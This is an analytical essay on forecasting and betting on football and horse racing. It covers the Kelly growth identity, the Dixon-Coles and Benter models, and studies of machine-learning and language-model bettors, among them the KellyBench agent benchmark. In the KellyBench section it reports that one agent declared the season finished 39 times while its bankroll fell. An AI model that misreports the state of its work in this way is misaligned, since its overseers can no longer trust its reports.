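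Take a bettor who stakes the whole bankroll on every match and divides it among the outcomes according to a model's probabilities. For each outcome, let *r* be the true probability, *t* the model's and *m* the market's, after dividing by the sum to remove the margin *M*. The odds are then 1/[*m*(1 + *M*)]. If the outcome happens, the new bankroll is *t*/[*m*(1 + *M*)] times the old one. The average logarithm of this factor is

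growth = Σ *r* log(*t*/*m*) − log(1 + *M*),

where Σ means adding up over the outcomes.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a forecast *q* is from the truth:

*D*(*r*, *q*) = Σ *r* log(*r*/*q*).

It is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. Since log(*t*/*m*) equals log(*r*/*m*) − log(*r*/*t*), the growth rate becomes

growth = *D*(*r*, *m*) − *D*(*r*, *t*) − log(1 + *M*).

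In words, it is the market's distance from the truth, minus the model's distance from the truth, minus a term for the margin. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents as bettors, and *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) give the identity for odds without a margin, when the last term is zero.

Suppose a home team has a 60% chance of winning a match that can't be drawn, the market gives it 50% and the model gives it 57%. The market's distance is 0.0201 and the model's is 0.0018, so without a margin the bankroll would grow by about 1.8% per match. A sharp bookmaker's margin of 2% subtracts 0.0198, so the bettor loses about 0.15% per match even though the model corrects seven of the market's ten percentage points of error. A margin of 5% subtracts 0.0488, which raises the loss to about 3% per match.

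The true probabilities are unknown, but the difference between the model's and the market's distances from them equals the difference in average log loss, which anyone can calculate from results. In Pitcan's Serie A data, the goals model's log loss was 0.0238 higher than the market's. With a 2% bookmaker margin, a bettor who staked the whole bankroll on each match, split across the outcomes in proportion to the model's probabilities, would lose about half of it every 16 matches.

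The ideal market for a bettor has inaccurate odds and a low margin. Goto and colleagues found no significant correlation between the size of the margin and the accuracy of the odds, so their results give no evidence that less accurate odds offset a high margin.

### Staking less than everything

This bettor loses so much to the margin because they bet on both teams. Backing both sides in the right proportions returns exactly the total stake at fair odds, but always loses part of it when the odds include a margin.

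A selective bettor in the same example backs only the home team, at odds of 1.961 when the margin is 2%. The expected profit is 11.8% under the model's probabilities, so the Kelly stake is 12.2% of the bankroll. If the home team wins, the bankroll rises by 11.8%, the same as when the bettor staked everything. If it loses, the bankroll falls by 12.2% instead of 15.7%. The growth rate is about 1.4% per match at this margin and about 1% at a margin of 5%.

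The Kelly stake is best only if the bettor's estimate of the probability is right. Past a certain point, staking more lowers the growth rate, and eventually even a bettor with a real advantage goes broke. Many people therefore stake a half or a quarter of the Kelly amount.

### The Dixon-Coles model

The statisticians Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles published the best-known football model in 1997. It gives every team an attacking and a defensive rating. A team's expected goals are its attacking rating times its opponent's defensive rating, times an extra factor if it is playing at home. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, converts the expected goals into a probability for each score. With 1.5 expected goals for the home team and 1.0 for the visitors, the chances are 48.8% for a home win, 26.0% for a draw and 25.2% for an away win. Dixon and Coles then adjusted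 the probabilities of the lowest scores, where the two teams' goals are not quite independent, and gave recent matches more weight.

*Non-Transitive Patterns in Sports Match Outcomes* (Van Ours, 2025) cites their work as evidence that a model could forecast better than bookmakers and make money, but those were the bookmakers of the mid-1990s, before Pinnacle existed. When Pitcan blended a model based on past goals with modern odds on Serie A, the best weight on the model was zero.

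### Benter's combination

William Benter's syndicate had more success betting on Hong Kong horse races when it blended its model's estimates with the market's odds, though it was betting against a pool rather than a bookmaker.

In pool betting, also called parimutuel betting, the operator collects all the stakes, keeps a fixed percentage and divides the rest among the winners in proportion to their stakes. Suppose people have bet $1,000,000 on a race, $100,000 of it on one horse, and the operator keeps 20%. If the horse wins, its backers share $800,000, so the odds are 8.00. After removing the operator's cut, the public's implied probability is the horse's share of the money, 10%. A new bet of $10,000 on the horse would lower the odds to 7.35. Bettors therefore reduce their own odds by betting, and they don't know the final odds until betting closes.

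A 20% cut corresponds to a 25% margin, many times what Pinnacle charges on football. But the operator earns the same whoever wins, so it has much less reason than a bookmaker to turn away skilled customers.

The method begins with a model that ignores the odds. The model scores each horse with a weighted sum of facts about the horse, the jockey and the race, and a logit formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* had earlier fitted such a model to 200 races. Its betting rule, which excluded longshots, appeared profitable, though 200 races is a very small sample for testing such a rule.

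Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, adds a second logit regression that combines the model's probability *f* with the public's probability *p*. Each horse's combined probability is proportional to

*f*^*α* × *p*^*β*,

and past races determine the two weights, *α* and *β*. If *α* is zero, the model adds nothing to the odds. The races should not be the ones used to build the model, because a model always looks better on data it has already fitted.

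Suppose the public gives one horse in a two-horse race a 50% chance of winning and the model gives it 60%. With weights of 0.4 on the model and 0.6 on the public, the combined probability is 54%. At odds of 1.95, the expected profit is 17% using the model alone and 5.4% using the combination. When a model's probability differs from the market's, part of the gap is usually model error, and the regression estimates how large that part tends to be.

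A model less accurate than the market can still improve a combined forecast if its errors differ enough from the market's. Suppose the market's probabilities are typically off by two percentage points and the model's by four. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average gives the model 20% of the weight and reduces the typical error from 2.0 points to 1.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model is zero, even though the model is as accurate as before. Pitcan's goals model may have got no weight because its errors were too closely correlated with the market's.

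Benter reports significant positive results from betting real money with the system in Hong Kong. According to Grady and colleagues, he staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount because the probabilities were uncertain, and limited his bets further because they moved the odds. His success is strong evidence that a model could beat the racing public, but he did not have to beat a bookmaker that learns from its best customers.

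### Training a model to disagree with the market

Benter uses the odds to correct a finished model. Hubáček and Šír instead propose training the model so that its errors are less correlated with the market's, even if that makes it less accurate.

Their argument begins with a bet on a team whose true chance of winning is 60%. The bookmaker estimates 50% and offers odds of 2.00, while the bettor's model estimates 90%. The model is much less accurate than the bookmaker, but it is right that the team is worth backing, and the bet has an expected profit of 20% of the stake. A flat bettor, who stakes the same small amount each time, only needs a model that correctly identifies whether the true chance is above or below the one implied by the bookmaker's odds.

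Hubáček and Šír simulated how a bettor's profit depends on the correlation between the bettor's probabilities and the bookmaker's. They generated both sets of probabilities, along with the true ones, with chosen correlations, and left out the bookmaker's margin. In one group of simulations, the bettor picked about 70% of winners throughout. Flat bets made 3.1% when the correlation between bettor and bookmaker was 0.85, but lost 5.5% when it was 0.95. The less correlated bettor was right and the bookmaker wrong in 8.1% of matches, compared with 4.3% for the more correlated bettor.

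This is consistent with the growth identity. In the earlier example, both sides have odds of 1.95 and one side's true chance is 55%. Suppose a crude model always identifies the stronger side but gives it a 75% chance. Its average log loss is 0.782, much worse than the market's 0.693. Here is how three bettors who trust the model would do.

| Staking method | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole bankroll, divided by the model's probabilities | Loses about 11% of the bankroll per match |
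| Kelly stake on the stronger side (49% of the bankroll) | Loses about 9% of the bankroll per match |
| Small fixed stake on the stronger side | Gains 7.3% of the money staked |

The identity applies to the bettor in the first row. The Kelly bettor keeps some money back but takes the 75% as correct and so stakes far too much. With half the Kelly stake, the bankroll would still shrink by about 1% per match. The right stake is 7.6% of the bankroll. The flat bettor makes a profit because the size of the model's error never affects the size of the bet.

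Hubáček and Šír's claim that a bettor can profit with "no information advantage" goes too far. The crude model in this example is badly calibrated, but it contains information about which side is stronger that the odds don't reflect.

Hubáček and Šír's proof avoids this requirement by assuming that the market's prices for all matches with the same true chance average out to that chance. This differs from calibration, which requires teams at a given price to win as often as the price implies. Suppose the true chance is 40% in half of all matches and 60% in the others, and the market is ten points too high or too low equally often. The assumption holds, but every team priced at 70% has a 60% chance and every team priced at 30% has a 40% chance, so anybody could profit without a model by backing the teams at 30%. In a calibrated market, the price alone doesn't reveal profitable bets, and a model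 can find them only if it contains information the odds lack. Odds can satisfy both conditions only if they match the true chance every time. Hubáček and Šír found that their basketball odds were close to calibrated, so the proof doesn't describe the market in which they tested the idea.

### What the training penalty does

An ordinary model learns by minimising the squared difference between its probability and the result. Hubáček and Šír subtract a second term, which rewards it for moving away from the market:

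(*t* − *y*)² − *γ*(*t* − *m*)².

Here *y* is 1 if the home team wins and 0 if it loses, and *γ* sets the strength of the reward. They would have preferred to penalise the correlation between the model's errors and the market's, but that requires knowing the true probabilities.

A little algebra shows that the substitute works differently. Let *p* be the best forecast the available data allow, including the odds. For *γ* below one, the expression is lowest on average when

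*t* = *m* + (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *γ*).

If the market gives a team 50%, the best forecast is 53% and *γ* is 0.4, the model should output 55%. This exaggerates the gap from the market by two-thirds but still favours the same side. The exaggeration makes more bets appear to clear the margin and changes the stakes in any system that uses the size of the apparent advantage. It doesn't by itself help the model choose sides, so any improvement there has to come from the way an imperfect model learns. When *γ* reaches one, the squared terms in *t* cancel and the formula pushes every probability to 0 or 1.

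### The test on basketball

Hubáček and Šír trained a neural network on player statistics such as shots, passes and steals. They tested it on 9,093 National Basketball Association games from 2006 to 2014, always training on earlier seasons. For 2010 to 2014 they used Pinnacle's closing odds, which had a margin of about 2.5%. For the seasons before that they used odds from several other bookmakers, with margins of about 4.5%.

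The study compared flat stakes with stakes that maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is expected profit divided by its standard deviation. The table shows returns on the money staked for the version of the network that did not have the odds as an input. The bookmakers' favourites won 69% of the time.

| Strength of the reward (*γ*) | Winners picked | Flat stakes | Sharpe stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.1% | 0.4% |
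| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.4% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 61.3% | −2.6% | −1.9% |

As *γ* rose towards one, accuracy fell but losses on flat stakes shrank. The return on Sharpe stakes peaked at a *γ* of 0.4 and was already lower at 0.8. Both returns dropped sharply when *γ* reached one, as expected from the algebra. Including the odds among the inputs made the network more accurate but slightly lowered the best return, to 1.5%.

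Flat stakes lost money at every setting, which is a problem for the theory because Hubáček and Šír developed it for flat stakes. But random bets would have lost roughly 3%, so the best flat result recovered most of the bookmaker's margin, and the network probably contained some useful information.

The profits came only with Sharpe stakes, which put more money on bets with less variance. If two bets have the same apparent advantage, the one at odds of 1.25 gets about 16 times the stake of the one at 5.00. Some of the gain may therefore have come from moving money to favourites, which often lose less per unit staked anyway.

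Hubáček and Šír call the positive returns statistically significant, but the 1.7% return is weak evidence of a profit. They calculated the standard errors from ten training runs of the network on the same games, so the 1.7% return's standard error of 0.14 percentage points measures only variation between runs and doesn't include luck in the results. Luck alone would produce a standard error of around one percentage point, even with a bet on every game. The 1.7% is also the best of twelve combinations of *γ* and inputs with Sharpe stakes.

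It is even weaker evidence that Pinnacle's odds are inefficient. The returns combine all nine seasons, with no separate figure for the Pinnacle years, and the simulation used other bookmakers' odds for four of them. A bettor also might not have been able to place the bets exactly as simulated. Pinnacle would have accepted a winning customer, but Sharpe stakes depend on the odds for a whole group of games, and a bettor can't know the closing odds on a late game when an early one is about to start.

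### A second test, on a betting exchange

Allerød and Bargisen (2025), in *Machine Learning in Football Betting*, applied the same idea to Europe's five biggest football leagues from 2017 to April 2025. They used odds from Betfair's exchange, where customers bet against each other and the operator took 5% of profits. Using the exchange made the test more realistic, because a bookmaker could have closed their account if they won. They did not allow for the effect of their own bets on the odds.

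Their model was built with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. It used the teams' recent points, ratings and days of rest, along with features derived from the odds. Betting whenever the odds offered value by the model's estimates shrank the bankroll by 10% a year with stakes based on the Kelly formula, capped at 1% per bet, and by 6.3% a year with stakes that balanced expected profit against variance.

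They then bet only when the model's probability exceeded the market's by 25%, which left about one bet for every five matches. The results became positive, at 3.0% a year with the Kelly stakes and 3.7% with the others. Limiting the bets to odds below 2 raised the 3.7% to 6.2%.

A model is most likely to be wrong where it disagrees most with the market, so it is strange that it should do best there. Allerød and Bargisen acknowledged that they might have fitted their rules to past data. They had kept the 2024–25 season aside for a final check, and the version that bet only at odds below 2 made no money in it. A limit of 2.5 would have made some, but they found this out only after looking at the season's results.

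The simpler rule was fragile too. The Kelly version would have made a small loss without the most profitable 1% of its winnings. Allerød and Bargisen also randomly resampled its returns 10,000 times, and it lost money over the eight years in a fifth of the samples.

The reward for disagreeing with the market had no steady effect on returns. At strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the Kelly version's annual returns were −1.6%, −4.0%, +2.9% and −3.5%. A real effect would probably have changed returns more smoothly, so the profit at 1 looks like luck. From strength 0 to strength 1, the typical distance between the model's probabilities and the market's increased, but so did their correlation, from 0.86 to 0.92. Allerød and Bargisen concluded that the reward, called decorrelation, does not do what its name suggests.

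### Machine-learning profits in the Premier League

Shams (2025) reports in *Accuracy Without Profit* that machine learning used to beat football odds but later stopped doing so. The data cover the English Premier League from 2000 to 2021. Shams trained three standard models on the odds and each team's last five matches, tested them from 2006 onwards, and retrained them every season using only past data.

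The odds were averages across bookmakers such as Bet365, William Hill and VC Bet, mostly soft firms, and Shams doesn't say in describing the data when they were taken. A bettor could usually have found a price at least as good as the average, but keeping accounts open at these firms while winning would have been harder.

| Model | Winners picked | Brier score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 51.1% | 0.638 | 0.3% |
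| LightGBM | 51.8% | 0.609 | −1.1% |
| Random forest | 52.8% | 0.586 | −2.0% |

Of the three models, the least accurate made the only profit and the most accurate lost the most. Shams calls this an "Accuracy Paradox" and suggests that accurate models bet too often on safe favourites. Luck is a simpler explanation. The profits and returns imply about 5,500 bets per model, nearly one on every match, so each return has a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points, and the differences between the models are small enough to be luck.

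The evidence that profits faded is not much stronger. XGBoost's bets returned 18.3% in 2014, the model's best year, and lost 15.1% in 2017 and 13.2% in 2020. With about 370 bets a year, luck typically moves the annual return by five to seven percentage points. Shams also splits the data right after the best year, which would make almost any volatile series appear to decline.

Shams infers that the market improved while the model stayed the same, because XGBoost's errors were about as large in 2015–2021 as in 2006–2012. A direct test would score the odds themselves in both periods, on the same matches as the model.

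Other evidence makes it plausible that the market improved. Van Ours cites a study of six European leagues by Erik Strumbelj and Marko Robnik Šikonja, which found that bookmakers' odds had become better forecasts over time. Van Ours also cites a review by Winkelmann and colleagues of 19 studies of the five biggest leagues, which concluded that profitable strategies exist but don't last or work across leagues. But a strategy that never had an advantage would show the same pattern, looking profitable in the seasons that led someone to publish it and unprofitable afterwards.

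Shams's results on staking are more convincing. Teams that XGBoost gave about a 60% chance of winning won only 49% of the time. At odds of 2.00, the Kelly formula would stake 20% of the bankroll on such a team, and the bet would lose 2% of the stake on average. A $10,000 bankroll grew to $11,611 with flat stakes of $100 but fell to $9,206 with Kelly stakes. This is the same problem as in the example with the 75% model, but on real matches.

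The study tested standard models without much tuning, so it doesn't show the limits of machine learning. XGBoost's Brier score was 0.638, even though the odds were among its inputs. In Serie A, the market scored 0.572 and the base rate 0.657. The leagues and years differ, but XGBoost's score is much closer to the base rate's than to the market's, so the model probably lost much of the information in the odds. Benter's regression would likely have given its forecasts very little weight.

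Bao (2026), in *Data-Driven Decision Making in Sports Betting*, reports better results for statistical models, using more than 5,000 Premier League matches between 2010 and 2025. The best of seven models forecast at least as well as the bookmakers, and betting on its forecasts made a profit. But Bao compared five betting strategies and highlighted the most profitable, which bet against home teams and avoided very high and very low odds. Home teams did unusually badly when the pandemic emptied the stadiums, as Van Ours notes from several studies, and bets on away teams were profitable for a time. Bao's data include those matches, so some of the strategy's profit may have come from an event that bettors could not have predicted.

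## AI agents betting on a Premier League season

The newest tests, on the 2026 World Cup, measure how well language models can read about two teams and state the probabilities directly. KellyBench, released in April 2026, tests their ability to write and run a statistical model of the teams' results, and gives each language model a bankroll to manage for a whole season.

### Live forecasts of the 2026 World Cup

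At the World Cup, the best of seven language models was as accurate as the closing odds. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for all 104 matches. The table shows the forecasts made two hours before each match, when the models could search the web. For the odds, the paper used the median probability from 15 to 25 European bookmakers, after dividing out each firm's margin.

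| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.497 | 0.842 |
| Closing odds | 0.498 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 | 0.846 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.506 | 0.859 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.511 | 0.865 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.517 | 0.871 |
| Mistral Large | 0.518 | 0.875 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.529 | 0.888 |

The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Gemini and the odds runs from 0.006 worse to 0.008 better. Pitcan's goals model trailed the market by 0.0145 in Serie A. Gemini was therefore probably closer to the market than a standard goals model would be, although the competitions differ.

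Some of this accuracy may have come from the odds. With web search, the models' written explanations mentioned odds or betting markets 60 percentage points more often than without it. Forecasts made a day before the matches had an average Brier score of 0.512 with search and 0.535 without. Search also gave the models injury news and recent form, so the comparison doesn't show how much they gained from reading the odds. A test that allowed team news but hid the odds would separate the effect of the odds from that of the news.

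Matching a bookmaker's accuracy isn't enough to make money. If a bettor staked the whole bankroll on every match, divided across the outcomes according to Gemini's probabilities, then by the growth identity Gemini's slightly lower log loss would add 0.2% per match, but even a sharp bookmaker's margin would take away 2%.

The models' probabilities also had an average correlation of 0.94 with each other, so combining several models removes little of their error. Before the tournament, Schröder and colleagues asked each model for the group winners under four different conditions. All 28 answers for Group K were Portugal, but Colombia won the group.

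### Virtual bets on the same matches

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, gave four models up to $100 of virtual money to bet on each match. The odds were mostly one bookmaker's opening odds, with an average margin of about 5%. The last row shows a simple rule for comparison.

| Bettor | Bets | Staked | Profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
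| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | $650 | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $1,471 | $118 | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | $322 | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | $10,400 | $1,041 | 10.0% |

The four models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Their returns differed mainly because they chose different bets and stakes. Claude often backed draws and outsiders, while Grok nearly always backed the favourite. Luck alone would typically move Grok's return by seven points or more and Claude's by about sixteen, so neither return is a reliable measure of skill.

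Ding and colleagues emphasise that no model had a better Brier score than the odds, but the best model was only 0.002 behind, and Grok and Claude had slightly better log loss than the odds. In the paper's table, Grok made a 33% return on its five bets against the market's favourite, although Ding and colleagues write that such bets lost money for every model.

A larger problem is that the two studies disagree about how predictable the tournament was. The favourites in Schröder and colleagues' closing odds won 66 of the 104 matches, and the odds had a Brier score of 0.498. In Ding and colleagues' study, favourites won 71 and the opening odds scored 0.469. Opening odds are unlikely to be that much better than closing odds. One possible explanation is that Ding and colleagues counted knockout matches won in extra time as wins, although these count as draws for bets on the result. They explain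 how they treated penalty shoot-outs but not wins in extra time. They also found the knockout matches easier to predict than the group matches, while Schröder and colleagues' scores got worse in the later rounds.

If this explains all five extra wins, turning them into losses would cut the simple rule's profit from $1,041 to about $240, based on its winning bets' average odds of about 1.61. Grok's profit would shrink too, because Grok backed nearly the same teams.

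Other studies also tested models on the World Cup, including *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) and *AI World Cup 2026* (2026). *WorldCupArena* also asked for likely players, events and match statistics, and found that systems with similar accuracy on results could differ more on these details. All these tests use the same matches, so a lucky run for favourites would affect them all.

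### The KellyBench season

KellyBench simulates the 2023–24 Premier League season for AI agents, which are language models that can run code and place bets through software tools. Grady and colleagues at the start-up General Reasoning gave each agent match results since 1993, player statistics since 2008 and past odds. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent received the closing odds, could update its statistical model and had to place at least one bet. It could bet on a match's result or on whether the match would have more than 2.5 goals. The simulation then settled the bets and supplied the new results and statistics.

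The season ended before the models' training did, so the models may have known the scores. Grady and colleagues blocked internet access and told the agents to follow a rule-based strategy or face disqualification. One GPT-5.4 agent noted in its reasoning that Manchester City had won the opening match 3–0, but followed its statistical model anyway. Remembering results would have helped the agents, so it can't explain their losses.

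Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reported on the first version, which covered eight models. Grady and colleagues later dropped three that struggled to complete the season. One of these, Arcee's Trinity, placed no bets in two of its three runs. The remaining five models each had five runs. The log-loss gap in the table measures how much worse the agents' probabilities were than the market's on the bets they placed.

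| Model | Average change in bankroll | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Log-loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. All five models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer models outperform them, so these losses are not evidence of what current models can do.

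Even the averages depend heavily on luck. Each run started with £220. In GPT-5.4's best run, a bet of £8.64 at odds of 10.00 on Arsenal's match against Aston Villa made £77.76, slightly more than the run's profit for the whole season. If that bet had lost, the run would have finished about 5% down, and GPT-5.4's average loss would have been roughly 16% instead of 8%. The five runs of each model also covered the same matches, so they show how much the agent's choices varied but not how it would do in another season. One run of a model like GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000, which helps explain why each model had only five.

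### Poor forecasts and bad staking

The log-loss gaps are the clearest evidence that the agents forecast badly, because they don't depend on stakes or on a few lucky results. They probably overstate the agents' weakness across all matches, since agents bet only where they disagreed with the odds. One GPT-5.4 agent compared its model with the closing odds more generally and got a log loss of 0.974 for the model and 0.971 for the odds. It concluded that it had no advantage and staked one penny on most matchdays.

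In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 lost an eighth of its bankroll on the opening match after overestimating newly promoted Burnley's chance of beating Manchester City, the champions. Burnley's odds of 8.00 implied a 12% chance after removing the margin, but the agent's model gave them 40%, which made the bet's apparent expected profit 221% of the stake. The agent staked £17 on Burnley, a quarter of the Kelly amount, and a total of £11 on the draw and on fewer than 2.5 goals, and lost all £28. The cautious staking rule limited the loss but couldn't correct a probability that was more than three times too high.

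The agent then rebuilt its model to combine expected goals with the bookmaker's probabilities, much as Benter did in horse racing. Its bankroll recovered from a low of £135 to £219, almost exactly its starting amount.

Promoted teams caused trouble in most runs, and 22 of the 25 runs had no general method for handling them. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, before the data began. One GLM-5 agent noticed this and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams.

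Other losses came from stakes that no forecast could justify. In nine runs the agent placed bets without a principled way of choosing stakes, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it. One Kimi K2.5 agent had a correct version of the formula, but a malformed command put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. Another Kimi agent declared the season finished 39 times while its bankroll fell from £220 to £40. These failures reflect the agents' unreliability, so they are not evidence about whether the odds are efficient.

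### Simple baselines and extra help

Grady and colleagues also ran a Dixon-Coles model through the season. It placed 249 bets and lost 15.4% of its bankroll. They claim that it beat all the language models, but by their own figures it beat three of the five, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost less.

Two people each spent a week on the same task. An AI researcher with no sports betting experience lost 4.3%. A person with two years' experience building football models made 5.1% from 39 bets, after testing about 260 possible inputs and keeping fewer than ten. The second person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance that those bets would lose money overall, so the profit is weak evidence that anyone could reliably beat these odds.

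People who had worked at betting funds helped write a 52-point scoring guide to judge strategy separately from results. It gives points for updating team ratings, treating promoted teams differently and allowing for false discoveries when testing many ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.5%, GPT-5.4 22.3%, GLM-5 17.3%, Kimi K2.5 12.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8.8%. The experienced human scored 73.1%. Runs with higher scores generally lost less, but the guide also rewards careful staking, which prevents bankruptcy even when forecasts are poor.

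Grady and colleagues then tried two ways to help Claude Opus 4.6. In three runs, they gave it a research report and more than 30 papers on football forecasting and betting. In three others, they ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents. The average final bankroll fell with both changes. The agents given the research read the report but not all of the papers, and the main change was that they used Dixon-Coles models more often.

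Giving the agents the scoring guide itself worked better. Over three runs, their average score rose to 55% and their average loss fell to 0.7%. Three runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and much of it could have come from smaller stakes rather than better forecasts. But the result suggests that the agents could do better with the right instructions than they ordinarily did.

### The cost of a 5.3% margin

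The odds in KellyBench came from Bet365, Gamebookers or Interwetten, with a margin of about 5.3%. A random bet at that margin loses 5.0% of the stake on average. Grady and colleagues argue that the margin doesn't undermine their results because most models lost more than 10% of their bankroll over the season. But a bettor pays the margin on every bet, so over a season it can take more than 5.0% of the bankroll.

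A bettor who makes 115 random bets, the average number for GPT-5.4, and stakes 4% of the bankroll each time would expect to lose 21% of the bankroll over the season at a 5.3% margin. At a sharp bookmaker's 2% margin, the expected loss is about 9%. GPT-5.4's agents usually staked 4% to 8% but lost only 8% on average. The margin alone could therefore account for their whole loss, and their bets may even have been slightly better than random. The comparison is rough because one of the five runs mostly staked pennies, and the lucky bet on Arsenal's match improved the average.

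Agents that placed more bets paid the bookmaker's margin more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 360 bets, and 360 random bets of 4% of the bankroll each would lose about half of it. The requirement to bet every matchday added almost nothing to losses, because an agent could stake one penny on each of the 120 matchdays, risking £1.20 in total with an expected loss of six pence.

The agents' failure is therefore only weak evidence that the odds were efficient, because the closing odds could reflect line-ups and late injuries that the agents had no news of. For a better test of efficiency, Grady and colleagues are considering sharp odds for a later version and intend to use odds from a betting exchange.

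## Betting exchanges and prediction markets as rival forecasts

Exchange odds are the main alternative to a sharp bookmaker's odds as a benchmark. On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other, and the operator holds the stakes and charges commission. The customers set the odds, so the forecast comes entirely from them.

### How an exchange forms its prices

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) uses a football match between Germany and Italy in March 2025 to show how Betfair, the largest exchange, works. Customers could back Germany at 1.93, the draw at 3.9 or Italy at 4.3. They could also "lay" Italy at 4.4, which means betting that Italy would not win. For each £1 another customer staked on Italy, the layer would gain £1 if Italy did not win and lose £3.40 if they did.

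Every offer on the screen comes from another customer. The 4.3 came from someone who wanted to lay Italy at those odds. If a backer accepts it with £1, Betfair takes £3.30 from the layer, holds the combined £4.30 and pays it to the winner. Economists call the customer who posts an offer the maker and the one who accepts it the taker.

The odds move as takers use up the offers. Only £135 was available on Italy at 4.3, so a bet of that size would have left 4.2 as the best remaining odds. A maker could then have tried to back Italy at 4.3, which would have lowered the odds for laying as well.

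On an exchange, bettors pay a commission and the gap between back and lay offers instead of a bookmaker's margin. The implied probabilities of the three backing odds added up to 100.7%. Betfair also took 2% of winnings, which reduced the effective odds on Italy from 4.3 to 1 + 3.3 × 0.98, or 4.23. Correcting all three odds this way raises the sum to 102.0%, so a bettor who took these odds paid about as much as at Pinnacle. At Betfair's former base commission of 5%, the sum would have been 103.9%.

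Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket work much the same way, but they quote prices in cents for a contract that pays $1. A price of 25 cents corresponds to decimal odds of 4.00. On Polymarket, a dollar held in reserve backs each pair of "yes" and "no" contracts, as *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) explains.

### Betfair against the bookmakers

In the best-known comparison, Egon Franck, Erwin Verbeek and Stephan Nüesch (2010) tested how well Betfair's odds and bookmakers' odds predicted the results of 5,478 matches over three seasons in Europe's five biggest football leagues. Betfair's forecasts were more accurate. Franck and his colleagues also tested betting with bookmakers when they offered higher odds than Betfair's prices justified. These bets did better than average and sometimes made a profit. Buchdahl later used the same idea with Pinnacle's odds as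 the benchmark.

The study is good evidence that an exchange can forecast better than ordinary bookmakers. Nothing suggests that Pinnacle or one of the large Asian firms was among the bookmakers it covered, so it doesn't show that an exchange forecasts better than a sharp bookmaker.

In *Inter-market Arbitrage in Betting* (2013), Franck and colleagues found arbitrage opportunities in 0.8% of matches using bookmakers alone, and in 19.2% when they added the exchange.

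An exchange makes arbitrage easier because one lay bet covers every other result at nearly fair odds. Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.20 on a team that a bettor can lay at 2.10 on the exchange. The bettor stakes €100 with the bookmaker and lays €107.32. If the team wins, the bettor gains €120 and loses €118.05. If it doesn't, the bettor loses €100 and gains €101.95 after 5% commission. The profit is €1.95 either way, and only one bookmaker's odds had to be too high. An arbitrage between bookmakers usually needs good odds on all three results, and each of those odds includes a margin.

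Exchanges therefore seem to serve the same purpose in arbitrage as the sharp bookmakers in Grant and colleagues' comparison, giving bettors a cheap place to bet against another firm's pricing mistake.

### Accurate prices, unequal returns

Whelan's dataset is much larger and more recent, covering Betfair's football betting second by second from 2022 to 2024. For 200,622 matches, he tested whether the last odds before kick-off were systematically too high or too low for favourites or outsiders, and found no significant bias. His reported test covers only the slope of the relationship between odds and results, but his estimates imply errors of no more than about 0.2 percentage points at any probability. An earlier study of 1,004 Premier League matches found that Betfair slightly overrated favourites. Whelan attributes that finding to a small or unrepresentative sample.

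This test measures only calibration. It still distinguishes the exchange from a typical bookmaker, because the average bookmaker's home-draw-away odds failed a similar test in Hegarty and Whelan's work.

Takers, who accept posted offers, nevertheless lost 2.5% on average after commission, while makers, who post them, gained 0.6%. These figures come from Whelan, who identified the maker and taker in about 900,000 bets placed just before kick-off.

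His model explains the difference by assuming, as in his work with Hegarty, that people disagree about a team's chances but are right on average. Someone who wants to back Italy can accept odds of 4.3 and be certain of the bet, or ask for 4.4 and risk that nobody accepts. The model implies that about three-quarters of the best offers on Betfair are accepted. At that rate, and with a 2% commission, the best choice depends on the bettor's own estimate of Italy's chance.

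| Estimate of Italy's chance | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Above 25.4% | Accept odds of 4.3 to back Italy |
| 23.1% to 25.4% | Offer to back Italy at 4.4 |
| 22.9% to 23.1% | Don't bet |
| 20.9% to 22.9% | Offer to lay Italy at 4.3 |
| Below 20.9% | Accept odds of 4.4 to lay Italy |

Bettors with the most extreme opinions become takers, accepting the odds already on offer, because they think they would miss out on the most profit by not getting the bet. If Italy's true chance is 23%, takers who back it at 4.3 lose an average of 2.6% of their stake after commission, while bettors who offer to back it at 4.4 and are matched lose 0.4%.

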